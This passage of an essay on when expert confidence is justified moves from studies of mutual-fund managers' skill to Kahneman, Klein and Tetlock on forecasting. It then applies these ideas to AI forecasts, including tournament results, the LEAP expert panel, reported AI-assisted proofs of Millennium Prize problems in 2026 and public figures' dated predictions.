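Berk and Green's model explains why skill might not show up in clients' returns, but it also predicts that clients should not lose to the benchmark. In a 2002 version of their paper, they calculated that the data were consistent with 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. Fama and French reject this and most of the model's other predictions about returns. Together, the funds they studied trailed their benchmarks by roughly 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year after expenses, and the worst funds did much worse than they would have if every manager could cover their costs. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argues that the model also treats changes in a fund's size incorrectly.

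Clients also do not always move their money as the model requires. Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, found that the persistent losers were funds that had done badly two years in a row and whose remaining investors did not respond by withdrawing their money. This helps explain the exception Carhart could not account for, and suggests that competition between investors is better at rewarding good managers than at removing bad ones.

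Part of the disagreement is about the benchmark. Fama and French used portfolios built from market data, which carry no trading costs and which investors could not always buy at the time. Berk and van Binsbergen used index funds that the investment company Vanguard was selling at the time, and they included managers who bought foreign shares. The Vanguard funds are closer to the alternative clients really had. Compared with them, clients' average alpha after fees was about zero, so on average clients gained nothing from the managers' skill. Against a benchmark like Carhart's, the average dollar in the actively managed funds trailed by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

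Choosing the best managers did not help clients much either. The funds that Berk and van Binsbergen ranked in the top tenth later earned their clients an alpha close to zero, and usually slightly negative, against the Vanguard benchmark. Against the other benchmark, the top tenth did beat the bottom tenth after fees, so clients may have benefited from avoiding the worst funds. Fama and French expected even the top 3% of past winners to do only about as well in future as low-cost index funds. A manager in that group may therefore be right to believe in her own skill, even if her clients can expect little extra return from it.

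## What this implies for trusting forecasts about AI

Kahneman thought that some confident experts have real skill. To work out when confidence is justified, he worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had spent much of his career studying the successful intuitions of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two questions to ask about any expert. Is the environment regular enough for the available evidence to predict what happens next? And has the expert had enough practice and feedback to learn those regularities?

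An experienced nurse in a newborn intensive care unit can learn to recognize serious infections because they have early signs and she soon finds out whether a baby she worried about was ill. Researchers who interviewed such nurses found that the nurses relied on some signs the medical literature had not yet described. A stock picker has no such reliable signs to learn from, because share prices already reflect public information.

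How far to trust a forecast about AI depends on what it predicts. Scores on standard AI tests seem fairly predictable a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with results on five tests. The median forecast was about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. But nobody has had practice forecasting when AI will outperform most professionals or whether it will cause a catastrophe, and the feedback may take decades. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is patchy in this way. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail.

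### Tetlock's two results

Kahneman's evidence against political pundits came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. After fifteen years, these highly educated experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such long-term forecasting was impossible, because small accidents can redirect history. They asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

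Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In forecasting tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency, he and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of participants in a given year "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which they kept performing well over several years. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the year-to-year correlation between forecasters' results at about .65, compared with .01 for Kahneman's wealth advisers.

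Part of that contrast may come from how much luck affects each score. A forecaster's yearly score averages many separate questions, so much of the luck cancels out, whereas the shares in an adviser's portfolio tend to rise and fall together. Still, a correlation of .65 is far too high to be luck. It also doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier study, because the tournament questions usually closed within a year, which made them easier to predict and let forecasters learn of their mistakes sooner. A good tournament record is therefore a much better reason to trust someone's forecasts about next year's AI systems than their forecasts about 2040.

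### Nobody competes away a good AI forecast

A good method for forecasting AI can keep working after others copy it, because AI systems don't get worse at a hard exam when everyone agrees they will pass it next year. In the stock market, when investors agree that a company will double its profits, they bid up its share price until the shares are no longer a bargain. Kahneman's main reason for doubting that stock pickers can have skill therefore doesn't apply to someone with a good method for forecasting AI.

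Forecasts can influence events in other ways, though. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, the head of an AI company who predicts a breakthrough can assign people and computers to achieving it. Success would then show that he could make his forecast come true, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't quite show foresight.

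Market prices also complicate the use of AI forecasts for investing. Suppose an investor expects rapid progress by 2030 and buys shares in a chip maker. If the share price already reflects that expectation, she may earn nothing extra even if she is right. She can also profit from a wrong forecast if interest rates fall or other investors become more enthusiastic. Funds that hold AI shares also tend to rise together, as funds of the same style do. Even a very large gain would therefore be weak evidence that her forecast is correct.

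### How many perfect records luck produces

AI forecasting resembles stock picking in that many people do it and few of their forecasts have known outcomes yet. Suppose 1,000 people answer eight yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a chance of (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, of getting all eight right, so about four will. The chance that at least one does is 98%. Another 31 or so will get seven right. Those with perfect records could truthfully advertise them and might sincerely believe they reflected insight. They would probably learn otherwise by answering eight new questions, since the chance that any of the four would get all eight right again is less than 2%.

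That calculation assumes that each person's answers are independent of one another, but forecasts about AI rarely are. A person who expects fast progress tends to give high forecasts for mathematics, programming and investment. In the extreme case, each of the 1,000 people tosses a single coin to choose between fast and slow progress, then answers all eight questions to match. If progress turns out to be fast on all eight, about 500 people will have perfect records.

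Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between a forecaster's success on any two questions is r, then n questions measure her accuracy only about as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at .2, which is an invented figure but not an extreme one, 40 questions are worth about four and a half. Someone who has been right about AI dozens of times may in effect have won a handful of bets.

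The forecasters may also be AI systems. ForecastBench compares such systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, and its organisers score several systems every two weeks. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a survey respondent points out that with enough attempts, one system will pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, and superforecasters were still ahead when it published the post. Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* updates those standings but interprets the results as a tie, because the margins of error overlap too much to show that any system is better than superforecasters.

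### The 2022 tournament

The best scored evidence on human forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. They forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The results are in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

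Overall, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But on AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
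| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How much more these results should make someone trust the experts about AI depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities, or about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. The evidence would then favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But if all four depended on whether language models improved quickly, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest single probability, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence would then favor the experts by less than 4 to 1. The second ratio is probably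 closer to the truth, since the same few companies' models achieved all four results.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, though both groups expected too much of it. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it, which would have made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on energy, but two areas are too few to tell.

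Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A person who always predicts no change can build up an excellent record on such questions and then miss a change that matters. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not reliably beat extending the trend.

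To learn whose views on humanity's long-term risks deserved most trust, the organisers also compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so neither side of the argument about AI risk can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. However, with only 38 resolved questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the comparison could have missed a modest link between accuracy and concern.

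### A famous proof, years early

The institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to get faster feedback. Every month it surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025 it asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Each of these seven mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

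On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

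The first proof is a reason to give some forecasters more weight than before. It does not by itself show that the median expert's forecast was bad, because an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If two panellists seemed equally reliable, but one gave a 10% chance by 2027 and the other gave 40%, the proof makes it reasonable to favor the second by 4 to 1. It counts far more heavily against anyone who had called the idea practically impossible.

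After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the Riemann proof came within weeks. This second surprise counts less against forecasters than it normally would, because both proofs came out of the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics, and a forecaster who missed that improvement was likely to miss both. Even the people closest to the work were surprised. Before its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI had its new model try all six unsolved problems, using up to 10,000 copies at once. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

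The panellists' reasons matter as well as their numbers. The top quarter of the experts, around 70 people, had given AI at least an even chance by 2030, and all of them now look farsighted. Many of these optimists had relied on a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to a solution, but a rival company solved it first. Others had argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers, and that reason fits what happened much better. Some of the pessimists gave low figures partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so their forecasts may have reflected the wait for the prize more than the difficulty of the mathematics.

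In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said that the Millennium question had not felt harder than others, but that only people's accuracy could show whether it really was harder. His answer is sensible given the illusion of validity, because how hard a forecast feels is a poor guide to how good it is.

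Other early results from the panel support the same conclusion. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment under the post noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked. The institute had not yet identified its most accurate panellists, and judging the panel's accuracy would require scoring every forecast, not just a few striking misses.

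In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, when AI could manage 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours.

Unlike the executives at Kahneman's firm, the panellists seem to have responded to such feedback. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared their answers from summer 2025 and nine months later on how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters had further to move because they started lower, and the two groups now nearly agree. We can't know before 2040 whether they moved far enough.

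### Public figures who named a date

Most people hear about AI from well-known individuals, whose records are much thinner than the panel's. One optimist, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year and a half. That deadline fell in July 2026. OpenAI published its proof two months later, so on a strict reading Hassabis was wrong about both the date and the team. He was still much closer than the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. In June 2025 the president said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on these problems.

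Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, also expected slower progress. In 2026 he speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, which was about 24 years too late. Tao understood the problem far better than most of the people betting on it, but he had no more practice at predicting when machines would solve it. He also made the guess in passing and gave no probability.

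Other optimists have expected too much. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four of them wrong. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The prediction marked correct was the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal.

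The success rate of one in five is less damning than it sounds because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also marks each prediction only right or wrong, so a forecaster who is a few months early gets the same mark as one who is decades early. Whether agents have "joined the workforce" is partly a matter of opinion. Hassabis, Tao and the others would be much easier to judge if they had given probabilities for many separate events, as the panellists do. They made only one or two dated claims each, so even a perfect score could easily be due to chance.
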